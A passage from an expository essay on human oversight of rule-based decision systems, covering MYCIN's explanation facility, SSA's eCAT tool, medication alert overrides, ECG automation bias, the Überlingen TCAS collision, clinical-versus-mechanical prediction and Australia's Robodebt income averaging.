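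In the early 1980s, Perry Miller, an anaesthetist and computer scientist at Yale, developed ATTENDING, a system that critiqued an anaesthetist's plan instead of proposing one. The anaesthetist entered the patient's medical problems, the planned operation and a complete anaesthetic plan, including the drugs for putting the patient to sleep and keeping them asleep. ATTENDING compared the risks of those choices with the risks of the alternatives and printed a critique a few paragraphs long. If an anaesthetist planned to use ketamine, which raises blood pressure, on a patient whose blood pressure was already high, such a critique would point out the danger and discuss other drugs.

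In critiquing, the person makes the first judgement because they have to commit to a plan before they see any computer output. A doctor looking at ONCOCIN's plan has to find a reason to depart from it, whereas a doctor using ATTENDING has already thought about the patient. If the doctor and ATTENDING disagree, two separately produced judgements conflict, which is a good reason to look again. Critiquing also suits fields in which good practitioners work differently, since the program can accept any reasonable plan without requiring the best one.

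A disadvantage of having the program critique a doctor's plan is that the doctor still does all the planning. That is reasonable for an anaesthetist with a familiar operation, but less so for an oncologist who would have to recall a detail from a long protocol. A trainee may have no plan to offer, and a hurried doctor may type in a rough one just to get the critique. An anaesthetist may also mistake a short critique for approval when the program had no rule about the problem.

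Curtis Langlotz and Shortliffe combined the two approaches in 1983, after doctors complained about having to override ONCOCIN's suggestions. In their version, the doctor entered a treatment plan, and the program compared it with its own and explained only the differences that mattered. This seems a good compromise where the rules are detailed but the doctor often has reason to depart from them.

### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

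To judge a recommendation, an overseer needs to see how the program reached it. Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations* how MYCIN made this possible. As it worked, the program recorded its goals in a "history tree". Each entry held one goal, such as identifying an organism, and listed the question or rules the program had used to pursue it. If a rule failed, the entry recorded why. If a rule needed a missing fact, backward chaining added a new goal, one level below, to find it.

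When the program asked a question, such as whether the patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY, and the program moved up the tree to the goal that the answer would serve. If the physician typed HOW and the number of a statement, the program moved down the tree to whatever had established that statement.

1. The physician types WHY. The program replies that it is trying to find the organism's category, and it displays Rule 37. It has already established that the organism is rod-shaped, does not hold the standard laboratory stain and can grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteria, a family that includes many gut bacteria.
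2. The physician types WHY again. The program moves up another level and replies that it needs the category to find the organism's identity, using Rule 3.
3. The physician types HOW to ask about the organism's use of oxygen. The program moves down and cites Rule 27, which gave 0.8 for an organism that can live with or without oxygen and 0.2 for one that lives only without it.
4. The physician types HOW to ask about the stain. The program replies, "You said so", and gives the number of the question.

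A physician who had entered the wrong stain result could catch the mistake at the last step, before the program recommended any drug. The third step is also useful because it shows that the 0.8 came from a single rule.

The program could print any rule in English because the team wrote all the rules from a library of 60 basic components, each with a template for translating it. The team did not have to write a separate explanation for a new rule made from the same components. More importantly for oversight, the program built its answers from the rules it had used, so the answers could not describe reasoning other than that which produced the advice.

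Physicians could also type questions in simple English. If they asked why the program had not reached some conclusion, it reported what had prevented the relevant rules from applying. New users needed time to learn which phrasings the program could process. It also could not make simple comparisons, so to find out whether two organisms were the same, the physician had to ask for each identity and compare the answers. No command could reveal a missing rule, such as one about alternators.

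### What physicians said they wanted

The MYCIN team believed that doctors would reject a system that could not explain itself, but for years it had only intuition to support this. In 1980, Teach and Shortliffe surveyed 146 physicians on the question in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*. Of these, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 were the 41% who responded from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty and local doctors.

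The physicians rated 15 possible requirements for a consultation system on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions scored highest (1.42), followed by being portable and available at any time (1.14). Common sense scored 0.75. Never making a wrong diagnosis scored −0.45, so on average they did not consider it necessary. They objected most to such a system becoming the standard for acceptable medical practice (−0.80).

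These answers make sense together if the doctors expected to remain in charge. A doctor can tolerate an adviser that is sometimes wrong if the doctor can inspect its reasoning, but not one that other people will use to judge the doctor. In a separate part of the questionnaire, the doctors were more willing to accept programs that helped them than programs that took over their work.

The sample was not typical of American doctors. Teach and Shortliffe acknowledge that they cannot generalise from it with certainty, though their recommendations state that there is "no reason to assume" a national survey would differ markedly. Private practitioners and doctors who had not signed up for the course expected less benefit from such systems, but their demands hardly differed from those of the other doctors, which makes it more believable that doctors ranked explanation first. The larger limitation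 is that the survey measured what doctors wanted, and doctors who want explanations may still never read them, or may trust bad advice more because it comes with reasons.

### Why a trace does not justify a rule

In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey describes trying to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. His tutoring program, GUIDON, could show students which rule applied but not why they should believe it.

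His simplest example is the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The drug settles in developing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. MYCIN contained the rule but not this reason, so a trace could only repeat the rule. An overseer may have to decide whether to break the rule, for example when no other available drug will treat a child's deadly infection. Without the reason, a doctor wouldn't know whether the drug could stain the child's teeth or kill the child, and so couldn't weigh that risk against the infection.

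The numbers in the rules had a similar weakness. One rule assigned evidence of 0.4 for *E. coli* if a patient with bacterial meningitis was taking steroids. Clancey explains that such a number generally combined how likely a cause was with how important it was to consider when choosing drugs. A physician who read "0.4" in a trace could not separate the two.

The order of MYCIN's questions could also mislead. A human expert who asks about alcoholism before steroids may have a medical reason, but MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so the order of its questions often depended on which rule somebody had entered first.

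When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. Engineers therefore could not have recovered all the missing justifications by asking experts. Clancey later recalled labelling his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", and thought a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

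In 1976, Randall Davis, who developed MYCIN's explanation facility, pointed out the lack of justifications. Later systems addressed different parts of the problem. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) built a prototype that reasoned from causal rules and adjusted its explanations to the user. ONCOCIN's designers separated the steps of a task, such as calculating a dose, from the medical rules, and the program could print both in English. Clancey went further in NEOMYCIN, a reworking of MYCIN that stated its diagnostic strategy explicitly, so it could explain why it pursued one possibility before another.

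William Swartout's XPLAIN, built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the early 1980s, came closest to answering the whole objection. Swartout supplied facts about cause and effect and general principles of treatment. From these, XPLAIN derived a program that gave advice on digitalis, a heart drug with a narrow margin of safety, and recorded the derivation. When the program prompted the user for the patient's blood calcium, it could explain that high calcium makes a dangerous heart rhythm more likely in someone taking digitalis.

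A recorded reason can also be wrong, since an expert who misunderstands a drug will supply a bad rule and a persuasive argument for it. But a pharmacologist can dispute a claim about calcium, and would have much less to examine if given only the rule. The drawback is that someone has to write and maintain the causal knowledge as well as the rules.

### When software narrows the overseer's reasoning

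Unlike the systems described so far, in which a person inspects the program's reasoning, the US Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) structures the person's reasoning. It takes examiners through the five steps for deciding whether an adult is too disabled to work. The steps cover whether the claimant is working, whether the condition is severe, whether it matches one on an official list, and whether the claimant could do their old job or, failing that, any other. Each answer determines which questions come next. The examiner makes the decision, and eCAT produces a document explaining it.

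Eli Talbert, a data scientist and US Army Reserve officer writing in a personal capacity, argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (2026) that this arrangement can make policy without anyone noticing. He writes that examiners must use eCAT at the first stage of a claim, and that it controls the order in which they consider evidence and the options they see. The document it produces then becomes a key part of the record that judges review. If the software makes a lawful line of reasoning impractical, that reasoning never enters the record, and a judge cannot tell whether the examiner rejected it or never had the chance to use it.

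Talbert's main example is version 9.0 of eCAT, which the SSA changed so that examiners could not "inadvertently" use one rule about medical and vocational factors to direct a decision. The regulation stayed the same. If it sometimes allowed that use, examiners lost a lawful option; otherwise, the agency only prevented a mistake. Talbert considers Immigration and Customs Enforcement a stronger example because it removed "release" from the recommendations its risk-assessment software could make. He cites an estimate that this halved the number of releases.

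*The Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011), by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, lists the SSA's aims for eCAT, which included complete explanations, a consistent format and easier training. Staff at the seven sites the evaluators visited largely thought eCAT met these aims. They found it hard to miss a step when using it, and one user insisted that only human error, not eCAT, caused wrong decisions.

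The evaluators also found offices that had received no training from the eCAT team, where most examiners decided the claim before filling in eCAT. The inspector general treated this as a training problem because the resulting document did not always contain the full reasoning. Deciding first also means that eCAT did not control how those examiners reasoned. But the document can mislead a judge, because it presents orderly steps that the examiner might not have followed.

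A second evaluation, the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Effects of the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011), sampled 500 claims that examiners had decided without a medical consultant's sign-off. The evaluators checked whether the files dealt with four policy issues, such as the credibility of the claimant's account of their symptoms, and found 11 omissions, all in claims processed without eCAT. Examiners using eCAT approved 39.1% of claims, against 50.0% without it. The inspector general interpreted this as greater consistency because the eCAT rate was closer to the national rate of 35.7%. But the evaluators did not check whether the decisions were correct, so the lower approval rate could reflect fewer mistaken approvals, more mistaken denials or differences between the claims.

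Claimants who lose can ask for reconsideration, then a hearing before an administrative law judge, then further administrative review, and can finally go to federal court. The judge can consider new evidence and has much more power over a claim than a doctor who comments on a program's advice. In 2010, hearing offices approved 71.3% of the claims they allowed or denied. Evidence often arrives after the first decision, so this rate does not measure how often that decision was wrong. Hearings took 426 days on average, and they cannot correct mistaken approvals, because a successful claimant has no reason to appeal.

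The inspector general's staff asked 75 judges and attorney advisers at the hearing offices about eCAT's documents, and 52 replied. Twenty-eight considered the documents an improvement, 8 considered them a partial improvement, and 11 saw no improvement. One respondent reported that judges were giving more weight to the first decision because it now came with a stated reason. Another complained of a "cookie-cutter approach" that made quick answers too easy. A third had trouble telling whether a medical consultant or an examiner had written an assessment. That is a serious defect, because judges must consider a consultant's assessment as medical opinion but may give an examiner's assessment no weight.

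These evaluations address only part of Talbert's criticism. They support the SSA's claim that eCAT makes examiners cover required issues, but they predate version 9.0, and a check for omitted issues would not show whether the software had discouraged a lawful argument. Someone would have to compare the software's options with those in the regulations to find that out.

The change in version 9.0 also shows that an editor has much more power than any other overseer. An examiner decides one claim at a time and a judge can reverse one decision, but whoever changes eCAT affects every examiner who uses it. MYCIN's designers separated these powers. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes how physicians used the consultation and explanation programs, while experts updated the rules through a separate program. A physician who found a bad rule could disregard it for one patient, but the rule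 stayed in force for later patients until an expert changed it.

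## How well people catch a rule-based system's errors

Letting a person reject a program's output reduces errors only if the person rejects incorrect outputs and accepts correct ones. A mechanic who cancels the battery order for the car with the broken alternator saves the driver money. If he also cancels the order for a car whose battery is worn out, another driver gets stranded.

### When review lowers the error rate

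Suppose a system errs at rate *e*. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly changes a share *f* of its correct outputs. The error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

The first term is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors the reviewer introduces. With *c* = 60%, *f* = 2% and 10,000 cases, a system that errs in 5% of cases makes 500 errors. The reviewer corrects 300 of these but spoils 190 of the 9,500 correct outputs, which leaves 390 errors, or 3.9%. If the system errs in only 1% of cases, the same reviewer corrects 60 of its 100 errors but spoils 198 correct outputs. That leaves 238 errors, or about 2.4%, more than twice as many as with no review.

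Review helps when the corrections outnumber the new errors, which means *ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*. Collecting the terms in *e* gives *e*(*c* + *f*) > *f*, so the break-even point is

*e* = *f* / (*c* + *f*).

A reviewer who catches 60% of a system's errors but spoils 2% of its correct outputs reduces the total number of errors only if the system's error rate is above 0.02/0.62, or about 3.2%. If engineers lower the error rate from 5% to 1%, the same reviewer goes from removing more errors than they add to adding more than they remove. At a 1% error rate, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors must spoil fewer than about 0.6% of the correct outputs to reduce the total.

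Review breaks even when exactly half of the reviewer's changes are right. In the example with 5% errors, 300 of the reviewer's 490 changes are right (61%). With 1% errors, 60 of 258 are right (23%). A hospital can therefore find out whether review is helping by checking a sample of the changed outputs, but it would also have to check unchanged ones to learn how many errors the reviewer misses.

The formula assumes that every error matters equally. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrong change, the break-even point falls from 3.2% to about 0.3%, and reviewing a very accurate system can still be worthwhile. The formula also treats *c* and *f* as fixed, but both depend on how often the program interrupts people, how it presents its output and what the reviewer knows about the case.

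### Medication alerts

Hospital prescribing software checks orders against rules about drugs. A typical rule fires when a doctor orders ibuprofen for a patient whose record lists warfarin, a blood thinner, because the combination can cause bleeding. An alert interrupts the doctor, who can cancel the order or override the alert, usually by picking a reason from a menu. A simple rule checks only whether both drugs are on the list, not whether the doctor wants a single dose or has already arranged blood tests.

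Medication alert rules fire far too often. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025) gives some idea of why. It advises hospitals to stop warning about duplicates when a patient is prescribed two laxatives or a drug to take only as needed, and to suppress interaction alerts between drugs in the same order set, a package of orders that the hospital itself put together.

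Clinicians override most medication alerts. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a preprint reviewing 44 studies, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) found that clinicians overrode an average of 79.8% of interaction alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. Override rates for allergy alerts can be even higher. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) found that clinicians had overridden 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts from a single year. The paper warns that overriding can become a habit, leading clinicians to dismiss the occasional alert that matters.

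Doctors should override useless alerts, so a high override rate is not in itself a failure. It matters how many of the overrides were appropriate, but the evidence on this is poor. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. This wide range probably reflects differences in alerts and standards of judgement as much as differences between doctors, so I would not put any weight on its midpoint.

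Even when most overrides are appropriate, doctors may be dismissing many real warnings. For example, a system might issue 1,000 alerts, of which 900 are needless and 100 warn of a real danger. If doctors override 765 of the needless alerts and 35 of the important ones, their override rate is 80% and about 96% of their overrides are appropriate, but they have dismissed more than a third of the real warnings. By the formula, review is still very beneficial here, because doctors who always obeyed the alerts would stop 900 sound prescriptions. But a hospital that bought the software to prevent the 100 dangerous prescriptions would prevent only 65 of them.

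The word "override" also covers several different things. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) examined one alert, which recommended blood-pressure treatment for people with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it in 742 of 1,243 firings (59.6%). In 283 of those overrides, they said they would repeat the blood-pressure measurement, and in another 188 they said they would review the patient's chart. These doctors had not rejected the advice, and measuring again before changing a drug is good practice. However, their stated reasons don't show whether they later did what they said.

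Clinicians respond better to alerts from more selective rules. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers alerts that fire only for patients whose genes make them slow to clear certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, but only 37 of the other 949 alerts (4%). They seem to have been considering prior use, which the alert did not take into account, rather than clicking through everything. Prior use is a reason to override an alert, though not a decisive one, because someone can tolerate a painkiller for a month and develop a bleeding ulcer later.

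### What fewer or firmer alerts achieve

If needless alerts teach people to ignore the rest, removing them should help. A randomised trial in nine intensive care units, published in *The Lancet* in 2024, tested this by showing alerts only for drug combinations that the researchers considered high-risk. *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, a summary by the American nurse leaders' organisation AONL, reports that staff gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations. The hospitals achieved this modest reduction by running fewer rules, which is inexpensive.

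Hospitals can also make the alerts harder to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a specialty hospital whose software sorted its alerts into three levels:

| Level of alert | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

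The level alone does not explain the differences, because the hospital assigned different kinds of problem to each level. Still, more than 50,000 reminders led to only 517 interceptions, so there seems to be little reason to make anyone read them. The interception rate for mandatory alerts also needs careful interpretation, because it does not distinguish dangerous prescriptions prevented from good ones blocked, and a rule that nearly always prevails will increase both.

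The benefit of drug interaction alerts to patients is surprisingly unclear, even after several decades of use in hospitals. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, searched for controlled studies from 1990 to the end of 2024 and found only eight, with 43,413 patients. The alerts roughly doubled the odds that prescribers would change their plan, but did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). That interval is compatible with either a useful reduction in harm or an increase, so the studies have not shown that alerts are useless.

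### Reading electrocardiograms with a program's help

Doctors reading an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, are prone to the opposite mistake, which is to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. This tendency is called automation bias. Most ECG machines contain a program that measures the waves, applies rules to the measurements and prints a diagnosis at the top of the page for a doctor to confirm or correct. The doctor can check the diagnosis against the tracing, which is printed on the same sheet.

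*Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error* (Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti, 2003) measured the effect in a randomised experiment. Thirty residents (doctors in specialist training) read 18 ECGs, half with the program's interpretation and half without. Cardiologists had determined the correct findings beforehand.

| Program's interpretation | Findings read correctly when residents did not see it | Findings read correctly when they saw it |
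|---|---|---|
| Correct | 53.1% | 68.1% |
| Wrong | 56.7% | 48.3% |

The residents were considerably more accurate when they saw a correct interpretation from the program. They were less accurate when they saw a wrong one, though that drop could have been chance (*p* = 0.13). Even so, the wrong interpretations almost certainly influenced them, because they agreed with the program's mistake 67.7% of the time when they saw it and made the same mistake 34.6% of the time when they did not.

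The program's reading is still worth showing because, going by the table, it raises average accuracy as long as the program is right more than about 36% of the time. But residents who see the reading can still be less accurate than the program by itself. When the program was right, they missed or misread 31.9% of the findings, and when it was wrong, they got at most 48.3% right. With these figures as *f* and *c*, review by these residents would have improved only a program that was wrong more than about 40% of the time. This calculation is rough because the residents wrote their own readings instead of correcting a finished report, so every finding they left out counts against them.

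ECG programs can be about that bad, at least by a strict standard. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (2025) compared automatic readings with a careful analysis of ECGs from 526 patients and judged about 39% of them wrong in some respect. More than half of the wrong readings missed something, more than half reported something that was not there, and some did both. (How these programs compare with neural networks is a question for a later section.)

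In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, Southern and Arnsten (2009) showed residents an ECG either with or without a wrong computer interpretation. They found no effect on how the residents read the tracing, but 30% of those who saw the wrong interpretation recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the others. A study that checks only whether doctors repeat the machine's diagnosis can therefore miss harmful changes in the treatment they recommend. The experiment used a single ECG, and the size of the effect could well differ with another.

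Doctors are also poor judges of when they have been misled. Novotny, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, had 30 junior doctors, half of them in cardiology, read 100 ECGs under three conditions. The doctors first saw no suggested diagnosis, then one suggestion that was deliberately wrong half the time, and then four suggestions of which one was right. A single wrong suggestion lowered accuracy substantially. The doctors' confidence bore little relation to their accuracy, so it is risky to ask for a second opinion only when the first reader is unsure. Offering four suggestions helped overall, probably because the doctors had to go back to the tracing to choose between them. But the right answer was always among the four, which a real program can't guarantee.

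### What happens in ordinary practice

Laboratory experiments have a weakness, since nobody's treatment depends on the answer. Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, examined the records of primary care patients in one Swedish region. Atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter are abnormal heart rhythms that can cause strokes, and doctors often treat them with blood thinners. The ECG program had diagnosed one or the other in 988 patients and was wrong about 89 of them (9%). Physicians left 36 of the errors uncorrected, and 12 patients received unnecessary blood thinners.

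That gives a *c* of about 60% in real clinics, the same as in the invented example. Physicians corrected 53 errors, so their review improved on the program's diagnoses if they wrongly deleted fewer than 53 of the 899 correct ones. They may well have stayed below that number. The 60% covers only false alarms. It may not hold when a printout wrongly describes the rhythm as normal, because the doctor then has less reason to look hard.

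A much larger study at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles, compared 159,630 ECG reports from a widely used rule-based program with the versions that physicians signed (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025, *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*). The physicians had changed 31.3% of the reports. They removed the finding "anterior infarct", a sign of a past or present heart attack, from 44.6% of the reports that contained it, and they often added findings the program had missed, such as an electronic pacemaker.

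So physicians do not simply accept the program's output. It is less certain that their changes were right, because Chiu and colleagues had no independent standard and counted any difference in wording as a change. Between 2011–12 and 2023 the share of changed reports fell from 42.2% to 18.4%, though not steadily. The program went through several versions in that time, and better rules would explain the fall. So would physicians growing used to accepting its readings, and the two explanations have opposite implications for safety. The study's figures on experience don't settle the matter either. Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of reports, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%. The paper describes this as a rising trend, although the most experienced group changed a smaller share than the group with 16 to 23 years.

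### Überlingen, where two authorities disagreed

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). People do not usually call TCAS AI, but engineers wrote its decision logic by hand. The accident is informative about oversight because, about half a minute before the collision, a crew had to choose between the program's instruction and a person's.

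TCAS queries nearby aircraft by radio, reads their altitude from the replies, and calculates their distance from the delay. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time until the aircraft are closest. At cruising height, it warns the crew of traffic when about 48 seconds remain. At about 35 seconds, if the aircraft will also be too close in height, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken order to climb or descend. Two aircraft closing at 700 knots are then just under seven nautical miles apart. The two units exchange messages before they issue their orders, so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

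The controller on the ground has no part in that exchange. The German accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic. Both aircraft are at 36,000 feet. |
| 43 | The controller instructs the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet, quickly. |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew complies. |
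| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction. The Tupolev's crew acknowledges it and continues down. |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent by radio. |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to increase its climb. |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), an early press account, puts TCAS's order to climb before the controller's first instruction. The sequence matters for judging the crew because, on the investigators' timing, a person they were used to obeying had already told them to descend when TCAS ordered them to climb. One pilot pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down.

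Following either TCAS or the controller could have kept the aircraft apart. If both crews had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed and the Boeing descended. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev's descent would probably have taken it safely underneath, though closer than the rules allow. They collided because the Boeing crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev crew followed the controller. The override replaced a correct instruction for the Tupolev with a wrong one, and it also made the Boeing's instruction unsafe, since that instruction was safe only if the Tupolev climbed.

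Problems in air traffic control and in the international rules contributed to this, so it would be unfair to blame it on a stubborn crew. The controller was working two screens alone. According to the pilots' website Code7700, his telephones were out of order and warning systems were offline without his knowledge. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators directed most of their criticism at Skyguide, the Swiss company that employed him. They also found that international rules on how pilots should respond to TCAS were ambiguous, so national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently.

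The BFU concluded that the only acceptable procedure is for the crew to follow the advisory immediately and then report it to the controller. Checking with the controller first would use up the time needed for the manoeuvre, and coordinated advisories work only if every crew can rely on the others to obey. International rules now also put the advisory above the controller's instruction, which reduced the ambiguity but did not change every pilot's habits. In June 2011, two aircraft near Bern passed within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. According to the accident summary that Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum, one crew had followed its advisory at first but then returned to the controller's instructions.

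### The case against override

TCAS is unusual because an override can make another aircraft's correct response dangerous, but psychologists have argued against overrides on much more general grounds. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota, compared two ways of predicting what will happen to a person. In clinical prediction, an expert considers the facts and forms a judgement. In mechanical prediction, a fixed procedure always produces the same answer from the same facts. The procedure may be an equation, a table or a computer program, so mechanical prediction includes rule-based systems.

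Some early studies used procedures short enough to write on a card. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) begins with a 1928 study of 3,000 American parolees. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable for each parolee. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and markedly worse at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for every case.

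Another study used a 30-item scale, with weights chosen by judgement, to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Across the five outcome groups combined, the scale was right for about 81% of 343 patients and the psychiatric staff for about 45%. Staff also judged each patient's outcome at a meeting, which would if anything have made the staff's predictions look more accurate.

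Grove and Meehl also summarise a meta-analysis of 136 studies in medicine, psychology, education and criminal justice. They counted one method as more accurate only if the difference reached 0.1 on their scale of effect sizes, which is equivalent to one method being right 60% of the time and the other 50%. The mechanical method was more accurate in 64 studies, the two were roughly equal in 64, and the clinicians were more accurate in 8. Those eight studies had nothing obvious in common. In most of the 136 studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula had and more, and neither training nor experience made much difference. The full report, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the average advantage of mechanical prediction at about 10%.

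This record is impressive, but it does not apply directly to rule-based systems. The most successful procedures were weighted formulas, typically fitted to data, and simple counts did less well. The researchers also excluded studies that let clinicians decline to answer hard cases while the formula had to answer them all. That was fair for their purpose, but it means the meta-analysis compares the two methods on cases the formula was built to handle, while most of the harm from a rule-based system comes from cases it was not built to handle.

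More importantly, the meta-analysis compares experts with formulas, while an overseer has both. Grove and Meehl argue that calling the two complementary is not enough, because when the formula and the expert disagree about a parolee, the board still has to release him or keep him in. We need to know how well experts do when they have seen the formula's answer and may overrule it.

*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) describes a decision rule that detected progressive brain impairment from test scores and was right in 83% of new cases. Without the rule's answers, experienced clinicians were right in 58% of cases and inexperienced clinicians in 63%. With the answers, they improved to 75% and 68%. Both groups would have done better to copy the rule. Their review raised its 17% error rate to 25% for experienced clinicians and 32% for inexperienced ones.

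### Broken legs

Meehl gave the standard reply with an example. A formula predicts, with 90% probability, that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you then learn that he has just broken his leg and is in a cast. It is right to ignore the formula, however good its record, because broken legs are too rare to have appeared in its data and this one will keep him at home. The snowstorm that closed the cancer clinic is the same kind of exception to ONCOCIN's dosing rule, as is the failed alternator in the garage example.

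The argument is correct, and it matters more for hand-written rules than for most formulas, because a hand-written system may have no way to take in the decisive fact. But it doesn't show that people can tell a decisive fact, such as the broken leg, from one that is merely unusual. Almost every case has something unusual about it, and an expert who treats each oddity as decisive will override the system far too often. The clinicians in the brain-impairment experiment presumably had reasons for each departure from the rule, and on balance those reasons were bad. However, they had the same test scores as the rule, so they had little chance of knowing a decisive fact that the rule lacked.

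Judges setting bail are a better test, because they see the defendant and hear things that a risk score leaves out. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied what happened when American judges overrode such a score. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. The paper offers suggestive evidence that these judges were more likely to use relevant information the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking recent events.

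Some people can identify "broken legs", the unusual facts that a rule doesn't account for, but most of the people we currently trust with overrides apparently can't do it reliably. I think this supports restricting the grounds for overrides more than abolishing them. Aviation does this with the collision-avoidance system TCAS. A crew may disobey an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, for instance by stalling it, but not because the controller disagrees with it. There are few exceptions, and pilots learn them in advance.

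A hospital or a garage can't list every exception in advance, but it can ask anyone who overrides the system to name the fact the rules left out. A colleague can verify a reason like "The clinic was closed by snow", and an engineer can add a question about it if it recurs. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that one of the most common reasons for overriding drug alerts was "Will monitor", which doesn't include such a fact.

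## Three cases where human review of rules was removed

Staff can be asked to name a fact that a rule left out, but this works only if somebody looks at the case and has the power to change the result. Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system did not require anyone to look. They used software to accuse people of owing money, or of fraud, before any official had examined the evidence. In Australia's current system for funding care at home, a trained assessor still interviews the older person but is not allowed to change the level of funding that an algorithm assigns.

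### Robodebt and the averaged income

In Australia, unemployment benefit depends on how much a person earns each fortnight. Claimants report these earnings to Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, while the tax office holds a figure for the whole year. From 2016, after a pilot with 2,600 people, a program that became known as Robodebt compared the two. ZDNet's *Ombudsman report shows Centrelink's data-matching tool was mostly a waste of time* explains that if the figures differed, the program spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights and compared this average with what the person had reported. A gap led to a debt notice with a 10% recovery fee.

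Dana is an invented claimant, and the benefit rates in this example are simplified. Dana works for the first 13 fortnights of the year, earns A$2,000 in each and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights and receives the full benefit of A$550 a fortnight. A claimant may earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and each dollar above that reduces the benefit by 50 cents. Dana has reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

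| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's real earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$550 |
| Her earnings according to the average | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due at the averaged earnings | Not claimed | A$125 |
| Alleged overpayment per fortnight | None | A$425 |

The average is A$26,000 divided by 26, or A$1,000. At that income, Dana would lose (1,000 − 150) × 0.5 = A$425 of her benefit each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights the alleged overpayment is A$5,525, and the recovery fee raises the bill to A$6,077.50.

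The tax office's figure and the arithmetic are both correct. The mistake is treating a yearly average as evidence of what Dana earned in a particular fortnight. At these rates, averaging gives the right total for somebody who claims all year and always earns between A$150 and A$1,250, because within that range an extra dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents whichever fortnight it falls in. Averaging can give a badly wrong total for people who move in and out of work, who make up a good part of those claiming unemployment benefit. Applying the rule only to claimants with steady earnings would have excluded Dana's case, but also many of the cases the government wanted to pursue.

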